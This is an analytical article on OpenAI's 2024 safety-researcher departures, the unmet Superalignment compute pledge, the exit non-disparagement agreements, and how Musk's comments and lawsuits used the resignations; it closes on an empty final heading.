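# Elon Musk's comments on the 2024 departures of OpenAI safety researchers

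## Who left OpenAI in 2024 and what they said

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Several colleagues who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had already left that year, and more followed. Leike criticised the company at length, Sutskever praised it, and some of the others gave no reason for leaving. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left a few years later, was among those who commented publicly. He had since launched a rival chatbot, Grok, through his own company xAI (Fortune, 2023).

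### The Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, for the benefit of all humanity. The Superalignment team focused on systems beyond AGI that would be far more capable than any person. Leike and Sutskever described the problem in OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and its main methods at the time depended on people judging a model's output. People cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are, so those methods would fail on the most capable systems, where alignment was most needed.

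The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, then run it at a very large scale. To do this, it would use AI to help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided, and it would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in a model's internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

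All this takes computing power, or "compute", which OpenAI also needs to train and run its products. The company therefore pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" ties the amount to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator quoted in *OpenAI*, a long post on the departures by the newsletter writer thezvi, made this point and wondered why people thought the commitment so big. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and it gave no timetable for providing the compute.

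Four days after Leike explained his resignation, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, according to six people familiar with its work. The team had a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said nobody had ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

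*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the relevant passage from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share of the company's compute at between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

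The claim that the team ran on far less compute than it had been led to expect seems well supported, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the exact terms of its pledge, because those terms were so loose. The pledge was a share of a fixed stock of compute, while the 1–2% is a share of everything the company had, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, providing 1% or 2% in the first would not have broken the pledge. But Murati's reported answer makes such a plan seem less likely, since she could simply have told Leike to wait. The sources are mostly anonymous and mostly close to the team, though different reporters got much the same account two years apart.

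### The resignations of May 2024

As a member of OpenAI's board, Sutskever voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part, Altman came back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never returned to work and had no role in directing the Superalignment team after that November. In their view, this left the team without the one person who had enough standing in the company to get it compute.

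He announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Within hours Leike posted on X, "I resigned." (*OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) dates this post to the Tuesday, but Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to 15 May, perhaps because of time zones.) Leike gave his reasons in a thread on Friday 17 May. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) noted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

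*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that it would integrate the team's work more deeply with the rest of its research, a change it said had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation was under way before either leader announced he was leaving. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company, arguing similarly that the work should not be isolated. Critics of such moves answer that a separate team is the surest way for safety work to get resources and a voice in decisions. The compute dispute is awkward for both sides, because OpenAI had a separate team that did not get the resources.

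The two leaders' statements were very different. Sutskever's contained no complaints. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Murati, its president Greg Brockman, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist. He wrote that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him.

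Leike thanked his colleagues and wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in the months before and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and effects on society. He wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company".

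Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's priorities and direction. He did not say that any product OpenAI had released was dangerous, mention the 20% pledge, or name Altman. He said the shortage of compute had lasted months and the decline in safety culture years. Five of Kahn's sources agreed that access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman, though one insisted that the trouble went back to the team's beginnings. Leike ended the thread by appealing to the people still at OpenAI to change its culture, which suggests he did not think the company was beyond repair.

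In public, Sutskever and Leike disagreed about where OpenAI was heading. Sutskever expected the company to get safety right, while Leike was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". But their exits shouldn't be treated as independent judgments of the company, because Bloomberg reported, according to thezvi, that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike.

Sutskever's friends and former colleagues have sometimes explained his departure differently than he has. Fortune (2024) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with him on the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, as saying in June 2024 that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. However, Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and Sutskever has not given this as his reason. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records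 that when a lawyer asked him under oath in October 2025 why he had left, he replied that he had "a big new vision" which felt "more suitable for a new company". He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, and Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported that it had reached a valuation of $32 billion.

He still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, which is a reason for some caution. But he wasn't protecting Altman, since in the same session he confirmed that he had written a memo to board members in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had thought dismissal appropriate. If he was willing to say that, he could presumably also have said that he left over safety, if he had. His stated reason therefore deserves real weight, though it may not be the full explanation.

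### The others who left

The departures had begun before May. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February and answered "no comment" when asked why. On 11 April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner, whom thezvi describes as an ally of Sutskever, had also worked on Superalignment, and some observers doubted that the leak was the real reason. Because both men were fired, they don't belong in a count of people who "quit over safety".

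Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone who quit over safety concerns. He worked on governance, or how OpenAI and the wider world should manage AGI, and left in April. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on governance, left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. Ryan Lowe, another safety researcher, said only that he had a few projects under way.

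In mid-May, Carroll Wainwright, then still a researcher at OpenAI, posted a tribute to Leike: "No one pushed harder than he did to make AGI safe and beneficial." Hetzner quotes this and Wainwright's remark that the company would be "poorer without him". Wainwright has since left too, but gives no reason for leaving in these remarks.

In late summer, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. Those who had left more recently included the co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close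 to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

The count is useful but rough. It comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who had been gone for four months, and it comes without a figure for ordinary turnover at a fast-growing company whose staff other firms were eager to hire. Executives with no safety role, such as the vice president of people, also left that spring. Kokotajlo added that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

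### The non-disparagement agreements

Another reason so many people had said so little was that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this on the day of Leike's thread.

The pressure to sign came from how OpenAI paid people. Many employees got more of their compensation in "profit participation units", a form of equity, than in salary. The paperwork they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose those units, including any already earned. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, and the people Piper spoke to had given the line little thought. They found out only on leaving that OpenAI's version also contained the ban on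 criticism and a duty to keep the document itself secret. OpenAI kept leverage even over those who signed, because former staff could sell their units only at sales that it organised and could exclude them from. Kokotajlo refused to sign and, according to thezvi, gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he was "genuinely embarrassed". He promised to fix the exit paperwork and invited worried former employees to contact him. OpenAI then e-mailed some of them to release them from the obligation, although the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had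 publicly confirmed they were free to speak.

This makes silence hard to interpret. If criticism could have cost someone most of their savings, an outsider can infer little about their views from a "no comment" like Saunders's or a warm goodbye, including whether they were hiding alarm. One commentator whom thezvi quotes thought it likely that Sutskever and Leike had both signed. If Leike had, he criticized OpenAI publicly anyway.

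### OpenAI's answer to Leike

Altman replied to the thread the same day, saying he was very sad to see Leike leave. He conceded that "he's right we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post, which was published on Saturday 18 May, signed by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and called early for its international governance, that it had put a great deal of work into releasing its model GPT-4 safely, and that its safety work would have to keep improving to match each new model. In the passage relevant to the charge that products came first, they wrote that the company did not yet know when future systems would reach its "safety bar for releases", and that it was acceptable if this delayed releases.

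The post never mentions the Superalignment team, its compute or the pledge, which were the easiest parts of the dispute to check. Its two authors promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", but Kahn thought they put much more emphasis on testing the models then in development than on theoretical work for more powerful future ones. Those priorities are close to the ones Leike had objected to, though they are defensible and many engineers would share them.

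At the end of May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which would review the company's safeguards for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. *OpenAI announces new safety board* (Morris, 2024) listed the directors on it as Altman, board chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman, the chief executive whose priorities Leike had disputed, would therefore help write the recommendations and, as a board member, help decide on them. OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model.

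## What Musk concluded from the departures, and whether it follows

In May 2024 Musk suggested on X that the exits showed safety was not OpenAI's top priority. This is a paraphrase of his comments, so the exact wording should carry little weight. He may have meant that safety was not *the* top priority, or that it was not even *a* top priority. The first claim is weaker, since a company can rank safety second and still take it very seriously. It is also easier to defend and closer to what Leike wrote.

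Musk held this view before the May resignations. He had already spent six months treating Sutskever's behaviour as evidence that something was wrong at OpenAI.

### Musk's remarks about Sutskever in 2023

Musk persuaded Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI in 2015. He described this to the podcaster Lex Fridman on 9 November 2023, eight days before the board fired Altman, and called Sutskever "a good human". In the same interview, which Mollman (2023) covered in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*, Musk said he had wanted OpenAI to exist because Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety. Musk had therefore made much the same charge against the head of another company before the 2024 departures.

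After the firing, Musk wrote that, given the risks of advanced AI, the public should be told why the board had acted so drastically. Late on 23 November the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has ridiculed people who fear AI, asked on X what Sutskever had seen. Musk replied within hours: "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" When another user suggested that the public might be missing some "bombshell variable", he answered "Exactly." Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, discussed these posts alongside a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a new AI. The project, called Q*, could reportedly do well on basic mathematical tests, and some staff thought it might be a breakthrough.

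Musk discussed Sutskever again at the New York Times DealBook summit and said that he had "a strong moral compass" and that the world should know why he wanted Altman gone. In December, Business Insider reported that Sutskever had become "invisible" at OpenAI. When an X user proposed that Sutskever join Tesla, Musk replied "or xAI" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist who helped fire*).

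These remarks went beyond the evidence. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, but that doesn't show that he was frightened, or that any particular discovery was the reason. Helen Toner, who sat on the board at the time and resigned after Altman's return, told the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust". But anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that disagreements between Altman and Sutskever about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm were central to the dispute. Sutskever's memo to the board accused Altman of lying, which fits Toner's account better.

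Neither account requires a terrifying secret, and the two may be more similar than they seem. A director who distrusts a chief executive may well distrust what he tells the board about safety. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner's further revelations in May 2024 dealt partly with the safety standards OpenAI had in place.

Musk's claim in May 2024 was more modest and easier to support. It concerned the company's priorities, which Leike had written about openly. Toner's statement doesn't refute it, because she was explaining why the board fired Altman in November, not why researchers resigned the following spring.

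### From resignations to priorities

A resignation by itself only shows that somebody left. To get from there to a conclusion about OpenAI's priorities, the argument needs three premises:

1. The people who left were well placed to judge how OpenAI ranked safety.
2. They left because of how it ranked safety.
3. Their account of the ranking is accurate.

Leike was about as well placed to judge as anyone could be. He had been at OpenAI for about three years, was an executive as well as head of alignment, and led the team that released InstructGPT, the company's first language model trained on people's ratings of its answers. When he asked for computing power and did not get it, he learned directly how the company ranked his work against other uses of it. He would have known less about teams he did not run, such as those monitoring abuse of the products.

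Almost any department head thinks their department deserves more, which is a fair reason to discount Leike's view of how much compute alignment should have had. It is a weaker reason to discount the complaint about compute as a whole, because OpenAI itself chose the 20% figure and announced it publicly, which provides a standard other than Leike's own wishes. The pledge's loose terms make that standard imperfect but still useful.

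Sutskever is a weaker witness than his rank suggests. As chief scientist and a board member, he saw a great deal up to November 2023, but he reportedly did not return to work after that. He therefore could not have closely observed the team's last six months, which include the months Leike complained about most.

It is harder to show that people left because of how the company ranked safety. Leike did, by his own account. By the end of May he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, "to continue the superalignment mission", according to a post quoted by Fortune. He planned to work on automated alignment research and on ways for people to supervise more capable systems, much the same programme he had run at OpenAI. This suggests that he objected to conditions at OpenAI, and had neither lost interest in the work nor decided that no AI company should do it. His new job also gave him a stake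 in OpenAI looking bad, although he had published his criticism before he announced the move.

Kokotajlo's case supports Musk too, though less directly, because his complaint was about trust in the leadership. People familiar with the company told the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman in particular, and one described trust collapsing "bit by bit, like dominoes". Distrusting a chief executive is different from thinking the company ranks safety too low. A company could put safety first in its stated policy and even its budget, and still lose staff who did not believe its leader would stick to that under pressure. In practice the two complaints overlap a good deal, since one source told Samuel that employees had gradually stopped believing OpenAI when it said it valued something.

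Sutskever's farewell and his later testimony about why he left don't fit Musk's conclusion. Counting him on Musk's side requires arguing that he was hiding his real reason. The non-disparagement agreements make that possible, but a suspicion that someone is concealing a view isn't evidence of what the view is. Musk had praised Sutskever's moral judgment in 2023, so it would be odd for him to trust it when Sutskever voted against Altman but not when Sutskever endorsed Altman.

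The departures of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, who were fired, and Saunders, who gave no reason, prove little either way. The firings might show that OpenAI wanted to get rid of its safety researchers, but only if there were evidence that the alleged leaks were a pretext.

The number of departures is weaker evidence for Musk's conclusion than it might seem. Soon after the resignations, one blogger asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI, and found that on average more than 70% had left. A reader then asked GPT-4o the same question about AI capabilities, and found that 60% of those people had left too. The test is very crude because chatbots tend to name famous researchers, who get a lot of job offers. Still, it suggests that much of the turnover had nothing to do with safety.

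The part of the account about compute has the best support, from the six people who spoke to Fortune (2024). Altman's reply to Leike did not dispute any specific complaint. Leike's broader statement, that safety culture had taken second place to products for years, is much harder for an outsider to check because it is a judgment about many decisions and he gave no examples.

So Musk's inference holds for Leike and probably for Kokotajlo, but not for the departures as a group. His conclusion is quite likely true, but the departures are not the best reason to believe it. Leike's statement and the reports about compute would support it nearly as well if he had stayed. His resignation adds some assurance that he meant what he wrote, since he gave up a senior position that he said was among the hardest things he had ever had to leave.

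### What the evidence of May 2024 could support

"Safety is not the top priority" is a fairly weak claim, since it would be true of a company that ranked safety a close second. Priorities are easiest to see when two aims compete for the same resource, as safety research and products did for computing power at OpenAI. If safety research had come first, its leaders would probably have won most of those contests, or at least got what the company had promised them. By most accounts they routinely lost. This is decent evidence for the weak claim, even though safety and products also compete for other things.

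"OpenAI neglected safety" is a stronger claim than saying that it put something else first, because it means the company did too little on safety. The evidence for it was mixed. In their post of 18 May, Altman and Brockman pointed to OpenAI's continuing work against misuse of GPT-4 and to the Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for assessing dangerous capabilities that the company had adopted in 2023. John Schulman took over Leike's responsibility for AGI safety, though without a dedicated team. This doesn't show that the company was doing enough, but it is hard to reconcile with a general neglect of safety. There is much better support for the narrower charge that OpenAI neglected long-term alignment research compared with what it had promised.

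The evidence, including Leike's thread, gave almost no support to a third claim, that OpenAI's products were unsafe. The Superalignment team worked on future systems, so its shortage of compute is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe to release. The data scientist Colin Fraser, who thought the team's work was closer to science fiction than to research, said he knew that OpenAI invested in preventing abuse of its products and harmful output.

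Some people argued that the resignations were too mild to mean anything. They reasoned that if Sutskever and Leike had believed OpenAI was about to destroy humanity, the two would have broken any agreement in order to warn people, rather than just posting about leaving. This argument weakens the idea that a catastrophe was imminent, and with it the more dramatic reading of Musk's "something scared Ilya", but it doesn't weaken the claim about priorities. Someone who thinks a company is badly unprepared for a danger some years away, and is unsure when it will arrive, can reasonably decide that resigning is the proportionate response.

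Arthur Breitman, a blockchain developer, was close to right before Leike had explained his departure. His default explanation was that OpenAI's culture and priorities had shifted, so that safety teams were not getting staff or chips, rather than that the company was about to release something catastrophic. He had low confidence in this explanation but high confidence that it was near the best guess an outsider could make. Leike's thread and the compute reports later confirmed much of it.

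### Musk's interest in the conclusion

Musk had several reasons to want people to believe that OpenAI did not put safety first. He had left its board in 2018 after a power struggle, he ran a competitor, and he was already suing the company. In March 2024, OpenAI responded to the suit with a blog post alleging that he "sued us when we started making meaningful progress", as Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit*.

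Musk was also recruiting. The day after Sutskever resigned, *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) reported speculation by Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times that Sutskever might go to work for Musk, who had offered him a job at xAI in December. Sutskever did not join xAI. By September, Fortune (2024) described Musk as pressing hard to hire the best researchers for xAI, even at Tesla's expense, while he bought 100,000 Nvidia chips to train its models. Because xAI needed scarce researchers, it stood to gain if people thought OpenAI treated its researchers badly.

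Musk had been off OpenAI's board for six years and was drawing a conclusion from public events. Anyone could check those events, so these interests can't make his inference better or worse. They also can't affect whether Leike was right, since Leike did not get his view of OpenAI from Musk. They would matter a great deal if Musk had said that an OpenAI employee told him privately that the company ignored safety warnings. Readers would then have to decide whether to take his word, and his rivalry with Altman would be a good reason for caution.

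Musk's interests should make readers more careful about what he chose to emphasise. A litigant has good reason to cite the resignation that helps his case and pass over the farewell that doesn't. His motives also became an issue when the lawsuit reached trial in 2026. He presented himself there as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI was right, Musk was inconsistent, but neither that inconsistency nor xAI's own safety record would show that OpenAI had given the Superalignment team its compute.

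### Who agreed, who disagreed and who answered

Commentators without Musk's stake in the matter reached similar conclusions. Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare on 22 May, called the resignations and the end of the Superalignment team "very bad news". He relied on OpenAI's own statements, so readers didn't have to believe that AI might threaten humanity's existence to accept his argument. The company had repeatedly said that it might, and in 2023 Altman had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On this reasoning, closing the team looks bad by the company's own standards. This argument is better than counting resignations because it doesn't depend on guessing why each person left.

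The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, suspected that the cause was the company's attitude to safety rather than the frightening new algorithm many people had speculated about. In *Chaos and tension at OpenAI*, Marcus (2024) added that people do not leave companies worth $86 billion "for nothing". That is true, but they leave for many reasons, including to start a company, as Sutskever did. Marcus also cited Musk's lawsuit to support the idea that OpenAI had left its mission behind, so his agreement with Musk was not entirely independent. Musk, Marcus and Salib were also looking at largely the same few events, so their agreement doesn't make the evidence stronger.

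Many of those who disagreed thought OpenAI had been right to downgrade the team's work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it made no sense to worry urgently about controlling superhuman AI before anyone had the first hint of a design for "a system smarter than a house cat". He was not surprised that others at OpenAI had wanted to marginalise the group. Another commentator thought the team's research approach was poor and was glad to see the resources go elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raised the possibility that OpenAI had overestimated the risk of AGI.

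These objections affect whether Musk's conclusion follows. If OpenAI had decided that superintelligence was further off than it once thought, or that a different kind of safety research was more promising, closing the team could have been a reasonable change of plan rather than a sign that it cared less. The journalist Timothy Lee, who was not himself worried about existential risk, asked Altman whether he no longer thought AI was dangerous, or thought the team had the wrong approach or had been badly managed. Lee also asked whether the team's resources would go into a new effort. Altman and Brockman answered none of these questions in their post, so outsiders could tell that the team had lost out but not whether OpenAI had good reasons.

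OpenAI, Leike and Sutskever do not seem to have replied directly to Musk's comments in public at the time. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) shows that Altman and Brockman were responding to Leike's criticism, and their post should not be read as a rebuttal of Musk. His comments were a minor part of the public argument that month, and some observers remarked that he had been unusually quiet.

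## How Musk's lawsuit used the resignations

Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, about eleven weeks before Sutskever and Leike resigned, so their departures did not prompt the case. He cited the resignations only when he sued again that August, in a different court. He had first accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking an agreement, and he now also accused them of never having meant to keep it. That second claim is much harder to show from resignations nine years after the agreement.

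### The first suit

In the state-court *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), Musk made five claims, the first for breach of contract. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015, under which OpenAI would be a non-profit building AGI for humanity's benefit and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. He said the defendants broke it in 2023 by keeping the design of GPT-4 secret and letting Microsoft profit from it. Musk wrote at length about the dangers of AGI, but the breach he alleged concerned secrecy and profit. He mentioned Sutskever only as a scientist he had recruited and as a director who lost his board seat after Altman's return.

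Musk dropped this suit in June 2024 without explanation, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*. That was only weeks after Leike's public criticism, so the resignations evidently did not persuade him to pursue his existing claims. He may already have been planning the next suit.

### The passage in the federal complaint

On 5 August 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and a long list of OpenAI companies in federal court. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) is 83 pages long and makes 15 claims. The first is promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it, so that someone else will rely on it.

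The resignations appear in the complaint just before the legal claims, in a part headed "OpenAI Today". Musk first listed other signs of trouble, including lawsuits by news publishers, investigations by regulators, letters from US senators and complaints by the consumer group Public Citizen. In paragraph 141 he then alleged that OpenAI was continually losing employees and executives, and that they appeared to be leaving largely in protest against its "pursuit of profits at the expense of safety". The resignations were meant to support this allegation. He made it "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand. That phrase and the word "appear" make the allegation more cautious than most of the complaint, in which Musk also called the betrayal he alleged Shakespearean.

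In paragraph 142, Musk's lawyers give Sutskever and Leike as the first examples but quote only Leike. They write that he said he could not stay because he feared that safety and effects on society "have taken a backseat to shiny products". The quoted words are accurate, but Leike applied them to "safety culture and processes" and mentioned societal impact separately, as one of several areas that needed more effort. This barely changes his meaning, and his resignation does support the allegation.

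The public record doesn't show that Sutskever left in protest, but Musk presented him that way by including him in paragraph 142, without quoting him to that effect. In his farewell, Sutskever had expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI under a group of leaders that included Altman and Brockman, both of whom Musk was now suing. A complaint is one side's argument, so Musk had no duty to include the farewell, but a reader who knew only paragraph 142 would get the wrong idea of what Sutskever had said.

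In paragraph 143, Musk cited Kokotajlo's loss of trust in the leadership and quoted him as having hoped that OpenAI "would rise to the occasion" as it got closer to AGI. He also cited the Vox report that at least seven people had tried to push the company towards greater safety from within, then lost so much faith in Altman that their position became untenable. Musk described these as "numerous other departures", but the seven may include people he had already named, so adding them to the total could count some people twice. The Vox passage is about distrust of Altman, whereas paragraph 141 is about profits.

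Wainwright's concerns, in paragraph 144, fit the lawsuit best because Musk's case was largely about whether a charity had lost control of its own business. Wainwright, a former alignment researcher, worried that OpenAI's board "will not be able to effectively control the for-profit subsidiary", and that the subsidiary would not put the mission first when the incentive to maximise profit was so strong.

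### The amended complaints

Musk kept the passage and gave it much more emphasis in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) of 14 November. Shivon Zilis and xAI joined him as plaintiffs, he added Microsoft as a defendant, and the number of claims rose to 26. One of his three stated reasons for amending the suit included the departures. He alleged that OpenAI's safety practices had gone from "shambolic" to "affirmatively harmful", with "droves" of researchers resigning in protest or being forced out. *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (Blumberg and Burnson, 2024) gave the charge of sacrificing safety nearly as much prominence as the new antitrust claims.

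Some of the additions help Musk's case. John Schulman, who had taken over Leike's responsibility for AGI safety, left for Anthropic on the day Musk filed the federal suit, saying he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment. Miles Brundage, a senior adviser on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October and revealed that OpenAI was disbanding that team too. But Brundage's warning that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI did not single out OpenAI as worse than other companies.

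Mira Murati and Bob McGrew, who left in September, are odd people to cite for this allegation, since both reportedly played a part in denying compute to the Superalignment team. Musk offered no evidence that either of them left over safety. He also tried to strengthen the example of Sutskever by adding that the mission of Sutskever's new company was "pointedly" to develop safe AI. That mission shows that Sutskever cared about safety, but not that he thought OpenAI was neglecting it.

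In the August complaint, Musk's lawyers alleged that Wainwright resigned "because" of his worry about the board. In November they made this claim more cautious by replacing "because" with a colon, which kept the worry next to the resignation without alleging that it was the cause.

The *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) of 22 May 2025 repeats the passage almost unchanged. The judge had allowed Musk to rewrite only a few claims, so the repetition does not show that he had looked at the evidence again. The new version still describes the safety executive Lilian Weng's resignation in November 2024 as having happened "just last week".

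### What the resignations could prove

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025) listed what a plaintiff must show for fraud: a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, intent to make the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance, and damage. A promise counts as a misrepresentation only if the speaker did not intend to keep it when making it, so breaking it later is not enough. Musk therefore had to show what Altman and Brockman were thinking when they asked for his money and help, from 2015 onwards.

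The promise most relevant to the resignations is in an email of 24 June 2015, in which Altman described the proposed AI lab to Musk and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". The resignations do little to show whether he meant it, because they were about equally likely either way. If he was insincere, he would have gone on to favour products over safety, and people like Leike would eventually have left. If he was sincere but ChatGPT's success and the cost of competing with Google changed his priorities years later, Leike would have had the same trouble getting compute and might well have resigned in the same way.

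Musk's lawyers never explained how the resignations showed Altman's state of mind. In the fraud claim, they incorporated all the earlier paragraphs by reference, including those on the resignations, but did not discuss the resignations again. They did try to argue this way from an open letter that OpenAI employees published on 4 June 2024, which criticised the company's financial incentives to avoid oversight. Altman had written to Musk in 2015 that the lab would comply with regulation and "aggressively support" it, and Musk alleged that the open letter showed this had been a lie from the start. That argument has the same weakness, because the employees were describing incentives in 2024, nine years after Altman wrote to Musk.

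The complaint contains better evidence of intent than the resignations, because some of it dates from the relevant period. Musk quoted Brockman as writing that entering the field as a neutral, collaborative group was "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". He also alleged that Altman and Brockman had approached him in 2017 about converting to a for-profit, and that when he refused, Altman assured him that he was enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Brockman's remark may be innocent, since people can hold a principle and also notice that it is useful, but a jury could still learn more about the founders' intentions from it than from anything Leike wrote in 2024.

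The resignations were potentially more useful for a breach of contract claim, which did not require Musk to prove anyone's secret intentions. If OpenAI had bound itself to make safety a first-class requirement, the head of alignment's statement that safety had come second would be fairly direct evidence of a breach. Musk alleged such a term in the November complaint, but his examples of its breach were products rather than resignations. He cited products that hostile states and cybercriminals were using, and the transcription system Whisper, which he said had made up medical records. The difficulty with the contract claim was showing that a sentence in an email about what "should" happen was a binding term.

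Gonzalez Rogers ruled on OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions to dismiss on 1 May 2025. She dismissed the express contract claim because emails between the founders did not amount to a contract, but let Musk pursue an implied contract claim. She also let the fraud claim proceed, describing the alleged promise as one to keep OpenAI's non-profit status and structure, without mentioning safety. In an earlier ruling she had called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises.

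In the same order she wrote that "later activity cannot give rise to liability for an earlier fraudulent promise". She was explaining why Microsoft, whose relevant involvement began in July 2019, could not have aided a fraud that Musk dated to between 2015 and early 2019. Her reasoning shows how closely a fraud claim is tied to the time of the promise, but it does not rule out using later events as evidence of earlier intent.

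No jury had to decide what the resignations proved about fraud. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that Musk dropped those claims just before the trial in April 2026 to "streamline" the case. The two remaining claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which alleges that the defendants misused money given for a charitable purpose. Neither in itself requires proof that Altman was lying in 2015.

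### The former employees' brief

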